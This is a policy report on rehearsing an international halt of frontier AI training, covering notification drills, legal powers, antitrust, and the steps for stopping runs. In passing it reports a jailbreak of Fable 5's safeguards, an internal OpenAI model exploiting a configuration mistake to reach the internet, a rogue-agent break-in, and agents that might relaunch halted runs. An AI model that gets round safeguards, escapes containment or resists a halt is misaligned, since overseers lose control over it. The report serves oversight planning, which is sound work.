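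A halt line tested once an hour would reach the 455 straight passes discussed earlier in 19 days, but those passes would cover only the equipment and the operators. The Moscow-Washington hotline had been tested hourly for nearly four years when Moscow used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The message arrived at the American terminal in the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later recalled that he had not known the line ended there when the duty officer phoned to ask him what to do with the message.

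The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a more relevant problem, because it must reach many governments at once. Under a 1986 convention on early notification, adopted after the Chernobyl accident, states name contact points that must be reachable at all hours. The IAEA tests them through a series of exercises called ConvEx. The simplest level checks whether the contact points answer and how quickly. The next tests particular tasks, such as completing a report form or requesting help. The highest, held every three to five years, simulates a severe emergency over a day or more.

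For a halt, the correct response rate from such a test is the share of all messaged contact points that reply in time, including those with dead addresses, since a real message would not reach those either. If organizers message 50 contact points, ten addresses are dead, and 36 of the other 40 offices reply in time, the rate is 72%. Leaving out the dead addresses would raise it to 90%.

### A first series of four tests

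Each test in the table adds one difficulty, so that when a contact point fails, organizers have a good idea why. All four use the 30-minute limit.

| Test | What duty officers know | What the control team does | Failure it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Announced | day and hour | sends the message in office hours | dead addresses, missing keys, unclear wording |
| 2. No-notice | nothing | sends it on an ordinary working day | nobody watches the channel |
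| 3. Night or holiday | nothing | sends it when the deciding officials are away | codes locked in a safe, deputies without authority |
| 4. Main channel down | nothing | disables the main link at night, then sends the message by the backup | a backup that nobody monitors, or that fails with the main link |

A state that fails should fix the fault and repeat the same test before moving to the next one. In the fourth test, the organizers should physically cut off the main link rather than ask officers to imagine that it is down. Otherwise they could miss a backup line that runs through the same building as the main link. The hotline's designers gave it a radio backup, which justified its expense when a bulldozer driver in Denmark and a farmer with a plow in Finland accidentally cut the main cable on separate occasions.

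An office that acknowledged everything it received could pass all four tests. After the first test, the control team should therefore occasionally send a forgery, such as a message with an invalid signature or one that reuses an old number. The office should reject it and warn the other contact points through a separate channel.

### From the decision to the last acknowledgment

This invented timetable extends the third test to the companies. The decision comes on Friday afternoon in State A (Washington time), at 4 a.m. on Saturday in State B (Beijing time) and at midnight in State C (Gulf time).

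| UTC | Event | Time since decision | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 20:00 | States A and C vote for a halt | 0:00 | |
| 20:15 | State C's second officer releases the message | 0:15 | 0:15 |
| 20:16 | machines in all three states return receipts | 0:16 | does not count as a reply |
| 20:24 | State C's contact point reads the message back | 0:24 | 0:45 |
| 20:29 | State A's contact point reads it back | 0:29 | 0:45 |
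| 20:43 | State B's contact point reads it back | 0:43 | 0:45 |
| Sat 00:10 | the last company in State C acknowledges its order | 4:10 | 12:24 |
| 01:30 | State B sends its order to Birch | 5:30 | |
| 02:30 | the last company in State A acknowledges | 6:30 | 12:29 |
| 07:30 | Birch, the last company in State B, acknowledges | 11:30 | 12:43 |

Every state met its limits, and Birch still has four and a half hours to stop its run. The contact points finished within 43 minutes, about 6% of the total time, so a faster line between governments would have saved a few minutes at best. The order waited six hours at Birch because the only person who could accept it was on a plane. If a deputy had accepted it within an hour, the whole process would have taken six and a half hours instead of eleven and a half.

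### Failures and their signs

An outdated contact list can go undetected because a former official sometimes answers and forwards the message, so the office passes the test. A slow reply from someone who isn't on the list is a sign of this, and observers should count it as a fault even if it arrives on time. If every reply includes the current duty number, organizers can also use each test to update the list.

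Officers who have not understood a message often acknowledge it quickly, copy its wording exactly and ask no questions. To detect this, the control team can describe three training runs to an officer and ask which must stop. An officer who has understood the scope of the halt can answer in a minute, but one who has only relayed the text will need to find somebody else to answer.

The September announcements show how easily translation can shift a date. The White House wrote "by November 2026", which could mean before the month began or before it ended. The Chinese-language service of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, translated this as *before* November, while Beijing's own text had *in* November. The ambiguity did no harm in a meeting date, but the same slip in a halt message could decide whether a training run was legal. The control team should have a second person translate each version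 back into the original language and compare the result with the original message. If companies in one country ask about kinds of training that nobody elsewhere has mentioned, the translation has probably changed the scope of the halt.

Two states may also announce different start times while believing that they agree. Midnight on March 6 comes 13 hours earlier in Beijing than in Washington. If both governments announce a halt "from midnight" in local time, Chinese companies will stop first and may see American training continue for 13 hours. The exercise should include drafting a press release, because a release that gives a date without a time zone is an obvious sign of this problem.

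If a company starts saving checkpoints, or a duty officer calls people outside the exercise, someone has probably mistaken a drill message for a real one.

### Marking drills and interrupting them

Emergency services commonly begin and end each exercise message with a phrase such as "This is an exercise". In a halt drill, the phrase should appear in the message between states, the company orders, and every language version of each. The signature should also cover the phrase, so that nobody can add it to a real order or remove it from a drill order undetected.

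But an exercise marking fails if the rest of the message contradicts it. On January 13, 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran a no-notice missile drill during a change of shift. The recorded message included "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". One officer, who said he had heard only the second phrase, sent a real alert to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones, partly because it had not prepared one. A halt exercise needs a signed cancellation message and a public statement ready before it starts.

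Routine testing can cause the opposite mistake. On February 20, 1971, an operator at the US national warning center sent broadcasters a genuine emergency message, with the correct code word, instead of the usual Saturday morning test. Many stations ignored it, some because it had arrived at the usual test time. The center made several faulty attempts to cancel the message and succeeded only after 40 minutes. States could avoid this confusion by using the real keys for harmless text, as on the hotline, and separate drill keys for anything that looks like an order. A drill order would then fail the authentication check for real orders, whatever its wording.

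An exercise needs a phrase reserved for real emergencies. British and Commonwealth forces say "no duff", and American exercise planners often use "real-world emergency". Anyone in the exercise should be able to use the phrase, and the control team should then end the drill on every channel rather than suspend it. Each contact point and company should confirm within, say, ten minutes that it has stopped playing. The real message then goes out under a new number and with the real keys. The sender should not wait for every confirmation before sending it, but should phone any office that has not confirmed, because its staff may think the real halt is part of the drill.

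## Exercising the legal activation of a halt in each state

All the training runs are still going after every contact point has confirmed a halt message, because an agreement between states binds governments, while a company answers to the law of the countries where it operates. Until an official there issues an order under that law, an engineer who keeps training is doing nothing illegal, and an executive who stops at a foreign government's request may have to explain the loss to shareholders.

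A usable halt order needs a legal power, a finding of fact that justifies using it, a named recipient, a scope, a duration and a route of appeal. If any of these is missing, a company's lawyers have a reason to wait. No government has ordered a training halt. The closest case so far is Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export controls in June 2026.

### How Washington switched off two models

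Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

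The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as the Miami Herald reported. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the compliance window at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

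The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several older models, including a competitor's, could find the same vulnerabilities. After two weeks of talks, Anthropic had a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On June 26 Commerce let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30, 18 days after the models went offline, it withdrew the controls entirely.

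The table compares the June letter with an invented order to Alder, the developer in State A of the payroll scenario.

| Element | Commerce letter of June 12 | Invented halt order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | export control rules on military intelligence and emerging technology | section 3 of State A's Training Halt Act |
| Finding of fact | no specifics, by Anthropic's account | two of three states voted for a halt; the adjudicators' report is attached |
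| Recipient | Anthropic | Alder and every compute provider that hosts its runs |
| Scope | access by foreign nationals, which in practice meant all access | training runs on the agreed list; existing models may keep serving users |
| Duration | no end date | 30 days, to April 5, 12:00 UTC |
| Appeal | export control law exempts such decisions from most ordinary court review | a judge hears objections within 72 hours, and the order stays in force meanwhile |

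### A power made for exports

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

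Export law fit the order poorly. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specific countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights. Under Commerce's 2016 guidance, merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. A legal-technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

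Export law is even less suited to halting training. If American staff train a model on chips in the United States, nothing leaves the country and no foreigner gains access. Commerce could perhaps bar a developer's foreign employees from handling the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest use of the law. That would slow a run but might not stop it, and it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The June order therefore shows that a government can bind a company in an afternoon, but not that the US government could halt training the same way.

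Relying on export law also distorted the order. The worry was a flaw in Fable's safeguards, but because export law deals with foreigners, the order restricted foreigners' access. American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. Commerce issued the letter quickly, partly because it could skip the steps that normally force an agency to set out its evidence and say what would end a restriction. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

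A court can later strike down an order that rests on thin evidence. In February and March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a separate dispute about military use of its models. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge wrote of the government's justification, "The record is slim." She struck down the designation in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). An emergency ruling in the first week could end a 30-day halt, though a ruling that takes six months would come too late to affect it.

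### Who could stop a training run

Most existing powers over AI apply when a company offers a model to users. The table lists the main ones, along with the bills before the US Congress in early December.

| Law | Who would give the order | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | probably not |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | disputed |
| China's 2023 generative AI rules | cyberspace regulator and other agencies | no |
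| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | ministers, with Parliament's approval soon after | yes, but only in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | US Commerce Secretary | possibly |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | new regulator in the Commerce Department | apparently not; it controls release |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | US Commerce Secretary and the department's AI testing center | probably |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | US Department of Homeland Security | probably not |

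Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a developer's lawyer would say that this covers every training run. The Commission could answer that the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks arising from "development". These developers must also notify the Commission once they know that a run will cross a computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. Both readings have some support in the text, so an exercise should have lawyers argue them before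 a real order depends on the answer. It should also account for delay, because developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases.

China's 2023 rules let regulators order a company to suspend a generative AI service, but exempt developers that don't offer one to the public in mainland China. This gap may matter less than it would elsewhere, since the Chinese state has broad security laws and can pressure companies informally. Foreign governments would still want to know which office would sign an order and whether a company could refuse.

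Britain has no AI statute, but its Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. The emergency must threaten serious damage, for example to human life or the supply of money, and must have happened or be about to happen. The regulations lapse after 30 days, and much sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers did not use this power even for Covid-19. The power would suit a halt after a disaster better than one based on a disputed test result.

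*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the US bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a company could apparently keep training until it had something to release. The SAFE AI Act would go further by allowing limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow or on the inputs to its development. Computing power is one of the main inputs, so this comes close to a power to halt training. The Act's sponsors also promise emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take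 effect after 18 months.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and storing a model as well as using it, so an order might apply to training. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

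Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the bill would let Homeland Security order a shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. But Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as applying when a deployed model causes the harm. If so, it might not cover an unreleased model like the one behind most of the break-in. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum fine for defying an order as $20 million a day, so ignoring a 30-day halt would cost at most $600 million. A leading developer might accept that fine in exchange for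 a month's lead.

Governments can sometimes get what they want without an order. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 this summer and split it into restricted tiers after officials raised concerns, as Nolan reported. But companies can refuse such requests, as Anthropic had a few weeks earlier.

### Why companies can't simply agree to stop

If governments lack the power to order a halt, companies could agree on one themselves, but their lawyers might advise against it for reasons Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing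 products.

A safety defense may fail even if a court agrees to consider it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who could sue even if federal prosecutors did not.

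The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it and other developers pause similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk, but the companies also have little reason to trust that rivals will stop. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a formal pact, though they could still look like coordination. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause more credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

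A binding order largely removes the antitrust risk, because developers that halt to comply with the law are not conspiring with each other. Official encouragement protects them much less. In 1940 the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, despite their argument that federal officials had known and approved. A minister who phones two developers and asks them to pause together could therefore expose them to lawsuits.

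In an exercise, companies should respond separately to a fictional government order and never negotiate a pause with each other. The control team can ask Anthropic how long it would need to comply, but should not ask, in front of OpenAI, whether Anthropic would stop if OpenAI did. Participants should not disclose real release dates, prices or spare capacity. The competition lawyer who clears what the companies tell each other should also attend the discussion and have the power to end it. These rules reduce the antitrust risk, but a company may still want written advice from the antitrust authorities before it takes part.

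### What bank regulators rehearse

Regulators face a similar problem when a large international bank fails. They often have one weekend to act before markets open, and each country's authorities can use only their own legal powers. In October 2014 the finance ministers and central bank chiefs of the United States and Britain met in Washington, with other regulators, to rehearse the failure of a large bank operating in both countries. Later exercises added the authorities of the EU's banking union. In January 2019, 31 Nordic, Baltic and EU authorities held a two-day simulation with invented banks and about 300 participants.

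A halt exercise should copy the seniority of the first group and the breadth of the second. The public results are less useful because the agencies announced their aims and reported better cooperation but published few details of what went wrong.

The collapse of Credit Suisse in March 2023 was a tougher test. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready, which they had discussed with foreign regulators for years. Over the decisive weekend they chose a takeover by UBS instead, and the government issued an emergency ordinance to make it possible. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later found the existing framework sound but said authorities needed to do more work on the legal obstacles to using it across borders. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had lacked a sufficient legal basis for wiping out about 16.5 billion francs of the bank's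 bonds that weekend, and the regulator appealed.

Preparation probably still helped, because officials knew each other and had a second option. But leaders may abandon the rehearsed procedure under pressure, and courts may overturn the law they improvise. Halt exercises should therefore sometimes let ministers reject the prepared order, and then have lawyers examine whatever they do instead.

### Drafts, signatures and a lawyer told to object

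Each state should write its halt order in advance, leaving blanks for the date, the recipients and the list of training runs. The draft has to name the legal entity that controls each run, which may be a subsidiary. An outside lawyer should then look for ways around the order. Small errors are easy to make in a hurry. When four members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department about the Anthropic order on June 18, they once cited title 14 of the federal regulations, which covers aviation, instead of title 15 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

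The same letter contains twelve questions that would make a good checklist for a halt order. The members asked what the factual basis was, whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had first asked the company to act voluntarily, what would end the restriction, and who would decide. A ministry should be able to answer these questions about its own draft order before signing it.

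A timed, no-notice signature test would show whether the draft works. The control team sends the ministry an authenticated exercise message with the evidence attached. The ministry could divide the 12 hours allowed for the legal order into one to read the evidence, two for legal review, one for the signature and eight to reach the companies. Observers record how long each step takes. The official must actually sign a document, marked as an exercise and citing only the mock agreement, because saying afterward that they would have signed doesn't show that anyone could have reached them. Later tests can add complications, such as a minister who is on a plane or evidence too secret to show the company.

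After the signature comes a mock emergency hearing. A retired judge should preside, since a sitting one may later have to rule on a real order, and US federal courts don't give advisory opinions. The organizers hire experienced counsel for the company and tell them to win. The events of 2026 supply plenty of objections:

- The statute covers releasing a model, and this company has released nothing.
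- The government has not shown its evidence, or the evidence applies equally to a competitor that is still training.
- The order stops harmless research along with the dangerous run.
- The government is punishing the company for an unrelated quarrel.

Each side gets an hour to argue, and the judge gives a written ruling the same day. The control team then runs the exercise under both possible outcomes. If the judge upholds the order, the exercise moves on to the pause. If the judge suspends it for one company, that state's contact point has to tell the other governments that a training run is about to restart lawfully, and they have to decide whether to keep their own runs halted. The mock agreement should say whether a court's suspension counts as a breach, because a government with independent courts can't guarantee that its order will survive a challenge.

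Observers should grade the government on whether it produced its evidence and answered the objections, whichever side wins. A retired judge's ruling is only an informed guess about what a real court would do. Companies may also save their best arguments for a real case, which is another reason to use outside counsel. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Holding one mock hearing under that draft and another under one of the stronger bills would let legislators compare the two.

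### One state with a law and one without

Suppose two new states, D and E, receive the same message ordering a 30-day halt. Each has two large training runs. State D has a halt statute and a pre-drafted order. State E must pass a law first, and one of its runs has four weeks left. All the times are invented.

| Time since message | State D | State E |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | confirms the message | confirms the message |
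| 3 hours | the minister signs the order | lawyers report that no statute covers training |
| 8 hours | both companies acknowledge it | ministers ask each company to pause; one agrees |
| 10 hours | both runs have stopped | one run has stopped |
| Day 3 | a judge hears objections and upholds the order | the cabinet approves a bill |
| Day 14 | still halted | the lower house passes the bill |
| Day 28 | still halted | the other run finishes |
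| Day 30 | the halt ends and training resumes | the upper house is still debating |
| Day 35 | training | the law takes effect |

State E's law arrives five days after the halt has ended and a week after the run it was meant to stop. In practice State D would probably not wait that long. Once its companies saw a competitor still training, they would press it to lift the order, and the company in State E that had paused voluntarily would want to restart.

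Legislatures can move faster than this. The British Parliament needed one day, Saturday, April 12, 2025, to pass a law that let ministers direct steel companies to keep their blast furnaces running. But that bill was short and the main parties did not try to stop it, whereas a bill to halt AI training would have powerful opponents.

State E would do better to pass a standby law before any crisis, so that ministers can issue an order once parliament votes to activate the law. If the vote and the order together took 48 hours, the two states' halts would overlap for about 28 of the 30 days. State E's officials can prepare for this in a workshop without asking legislators to vote. In the workshop, parliamentary clerks work through the draft bill and record the shortest lawful time for each stage, who can shorten it further, and what happens during a recess or an election. Until the standby law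 exists, observers should mark State E's legal step "not met", however quickly its duty officer answers the message.

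## Exercising the pause of training runs

In the earlier example, a company has two hours after acknowledging a halt order to stop every run on the list. Stopping a single run is routine because hardware fails so often. While Meta was training Llama 3 in 2024, on up to 16,384 chips, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Software handled all but three of those interruptions without significant manual work. In a halt, the company has to find every run the order covers and then switch off the software that would restart it.

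### Seven steps to a stopped run

| Step | What the developer does | What the compute provider can do | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the jobs | lists every job, with its model and number of chips | lists every large block of machines in use | the two lists, compared |
| Save a checkpoint | saves one within minutes | usually nothing | the file's time and fingerprint |
| Stop the job | cancels it | shuts down the machines or cuts their network | scheduler log |
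| Prevent a restart | disables automatic restarts and permission to start new jobs | refuses to assign machines | a restart attempt that fails |
| Secure the saved model | encrypts it and limits who can open it | freezes the storage | access log |
| Keep permitted services running | leaves their machines alone | keeps those machines powered | users' error rates |
| Record proof | exports the logs | exports power and network readings | records that agree |

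Identifying the jobs is probably the hardest step. A large developer runs many jobs at once, and a job's name in the scheduler (the software that assigns work to chips) may not show what it trains. In July, OpenAI was trying to shut down a whole family of models and overlooked one checkpoint for six days. The control team should therefore compare the developer's list of jobs with the provider's. If the provider shows 10,000 busy chips that the developer has not listed, someone has to explain what those chips are running.

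Saving a checkpoint takes little time. The file holds the model's weights, the running averages the training algorithm uses to adjust them, and the run's position in the data. For a model with a trillion weights, the file is roughly 14 terabytes, of which the weights take up about 2. Storage that writes 100 gigabytes a second would save it in 140 seconds. Engineers should also compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone alters it.

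A canceled training job can start again. Schedulers can put interrupted jobs back in the queue, and separate monitoring programs may relaunch a run that has stopped producing output. AI agents now start many experiments themselves, and an agent instructed to keep a run working properly might treat the halt as a fault to fix. After the stop, an engineer should try to restart the run by every normal method, and every attempt should fail.

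The saved model needs protection because anyone with a copy and enough chips could resume training elsewhere. If the run later resumes from a file with the same hash, nobody has trained that file further, though somebody may have trained a copy of it.

### What a provider can see and do

A provider that rents out whole machines typically knows which customer has them, how much power they draw, how much data moves between them and whether any have broken. It usually can't read the customer's code, data or weights, because contracts forbid it and customers encrypt much of what they store. Steady heavy use of thousands of tightly linked chips suggests training, but the provider may not be able to tell which model the customer is training. A provider that also manages the customer's scheduler sees more, including job names and start times.

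The provider's ways of stopping a run are also crude. It can cut the power or the network, but it can't make the developer's software save a checkpoint first, so the run loses all progress since the last save. Cutting either one may also take down a chatbot that shares the machines. The developer should therefore stop the run, and the provider should do it only if the developer refuses or doesn't answer.

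Blunt tools are also the closest to ready. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) grade the readiness of tools that a halt might need. They give a high grade to controls on a whole data center, such as switches that turn off its chips or limits on the connections between them, and see no technological hurdle to these. Setting a limit on computing power also gets a high grade, while setting one on capability gets a medium grade. Restrictions built into chips or software get the lowest grade, which is for tools without working prototypes, and the researchers warn that software may be easier to subvert than other controls.

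*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes building some of the missing tools into a "Compute Pause Button", including chips that enforce a ceiling on computation and chips that need a license to operate. It acknowledges that not all of these are ready to deploy. A first exercise doesn't need any of them. Ordinary scheduler commands are enough if the developer cooperates, and a provider can practice cutting off an uncooperative developer on a job that nobody minds losing.

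### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

OpenAI's pause in August is the closest thing to a real trial of these steps. It mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. RL is harder to contain than pretraining because the model often runs code and uses software tools while it trains.

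Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working on its research clusters in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that a member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI had a second reason to stop on the night of August 6, when it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. The next day, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

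The fullest account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. OpenAI had paused RL on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was then still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence that the large run would be safe. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued.

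Work restarted in stages. OpenAI first restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code. It then reviewed workloads one by one, allowing some to resume under the new controls and sending others back for changes. It prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to the new environments. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to resume. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

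The same post gives details of the 30-minute rule for alarms mentioned earlier. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to dismiss the alarm or pause the activity. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own account says staff have to make it. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the activity continues for an hour after it is detected. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to generate their output.

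A halt exercise could use the same pagers and people, which would make it cheap and realistic. But the 30-minute rule covers one suspicious activity, whereas a halt order covers every listed run, including those that show no sign of a problem. Engineers who are used to proving that an alarm is false may also spend the two hours arguing that their run is harmless. The exercise message should state that they cannot contest the order on that ground.

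OpenAI chose what to stop, when to stop it and what could resume, so the August pause did not test whether it would obey an outside order. The pause also left the security problem unresolved. In September an internal research model exploited a configuration mistake to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of those models on October 1 but barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

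### Why a postponed run tests less

Anthropic paused some training this summer too. After the incidents it disclosed in July, it stopped training unreleased models in the riskier RL environments (simulated settings in which models practice tasks) for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better version of the monitoring software. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, judged this pause smaller than OpenAI's.

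In November Anthropic went further by delaying pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks, from that month to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary. The delay was a notable change for the company, which in February had dropped a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its controls.

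As a rehearsal for a halt, however, a postponement skips most of the seven steps. Nobody has to save a checkpoint, disable a restart or protect a half-trained model. Because the chips can be used for other work, a postponement is also hard to tell from an ordinary gap in the schedule. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use the time and chips for the later stages of their training. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. There is no public evidence that resolves the question.

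A postponement does test whether executives will give up time in a close race. It also shows why a halt order has to forbid new runs as well as stop existing ones. OpenAI's largest RL run was still only planned when the company put it on hold, so an order that covered only existing runs would have allowed it to start during the halt.

### Four levels of realism

The costs in this table assume $3 per chip-hour, and all the sizes are invented.

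| Level | What staff do | What it proves | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk-through | explain, with a real list of jobs in front of them, which they would stop and how | whether anyone knows who may stop what | half a day for about ten people | they describe the manual rather than what they really do |
| Dummy job | train a worthless model on 64 chips, then stop it | the commands work, restarts are off and the provider can cut off a customer | about $1,500 for 8 hours | someone stops the wrong job |
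| Small part of a cluster | stop a real experiment on 2,000 chips for 6 hours | real checkpoints load, and logs agree with power readings | about $44,000 | an experiment is spoiled, and faults that appear only at full size stay hidden |
| Real run at a planned checkpoint | stop a run on 100,000 chips for 6 hours | the largest runs can stop and restart while services continue | about $2.1 million | damaged files, failed chips, leaked secrets or a sudden drop in power |

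The dummy job is the most useful level for its price, since staff can run tests on it that would be unreasonable on a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The provider can cut its power without warning to see what survives. The control team can also start a second dummy job under a misleading name to see whether the developer's list includes it.

Stopping a real run at a planned checkpoint protects the developer's work, but it also gives the best engineers time to prepare. A developer could add the halt procedure to a maintenance stop that would happen anyway, and so lose only the extra hours. Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times, and 47 of those interruptions, nearly one a day, were planned for things such as software updates.

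Before a live test, the developer and the control team should agree on who can abandon it, and give that person a direct line to the engineers. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so the company may also need legal advice on whether it must tell investors about a pause in a major run, even one that lasts an afternoon.

### What a live test costs

The idle time in a live test costs

cost = chips × price per chip-hour × (hours stopped + hours to restart + hours of lost work).

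Stopping 100,000 chips for 6 hours would cost about $2.2 million at $3 per chip-hour, including 1 hour to restart and 15 minutes of lost work (100,000 × $3 × 7.25). The $3 is an illustrative round figure, because rental prices vary with the chip, the contract and the month. The same test would cost about $1.5 million at $2 and $3.6 million at $5. A company that owns its chips would use its own costs, which it probably won't disclose.

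A stopped run loses the work done since its last checkpoint. If the stop comes at a random moment, the run loses half the interval between checkpoints on average and the whole interval at worst.

| Time between checkpoints | Average cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $2.13 million | $2.15 million |
| 30 minutes | $2.18 million | $2.25 million |
| 2 hours | $2.40 million | $2.70 million |
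| 6 hours | $3.00 million | $3.90 million |

Stopping immediately after a save reduces the cost to $2.1 million. So for any run that saves at least every half hour, the timing of the stop hardly affects the cost.

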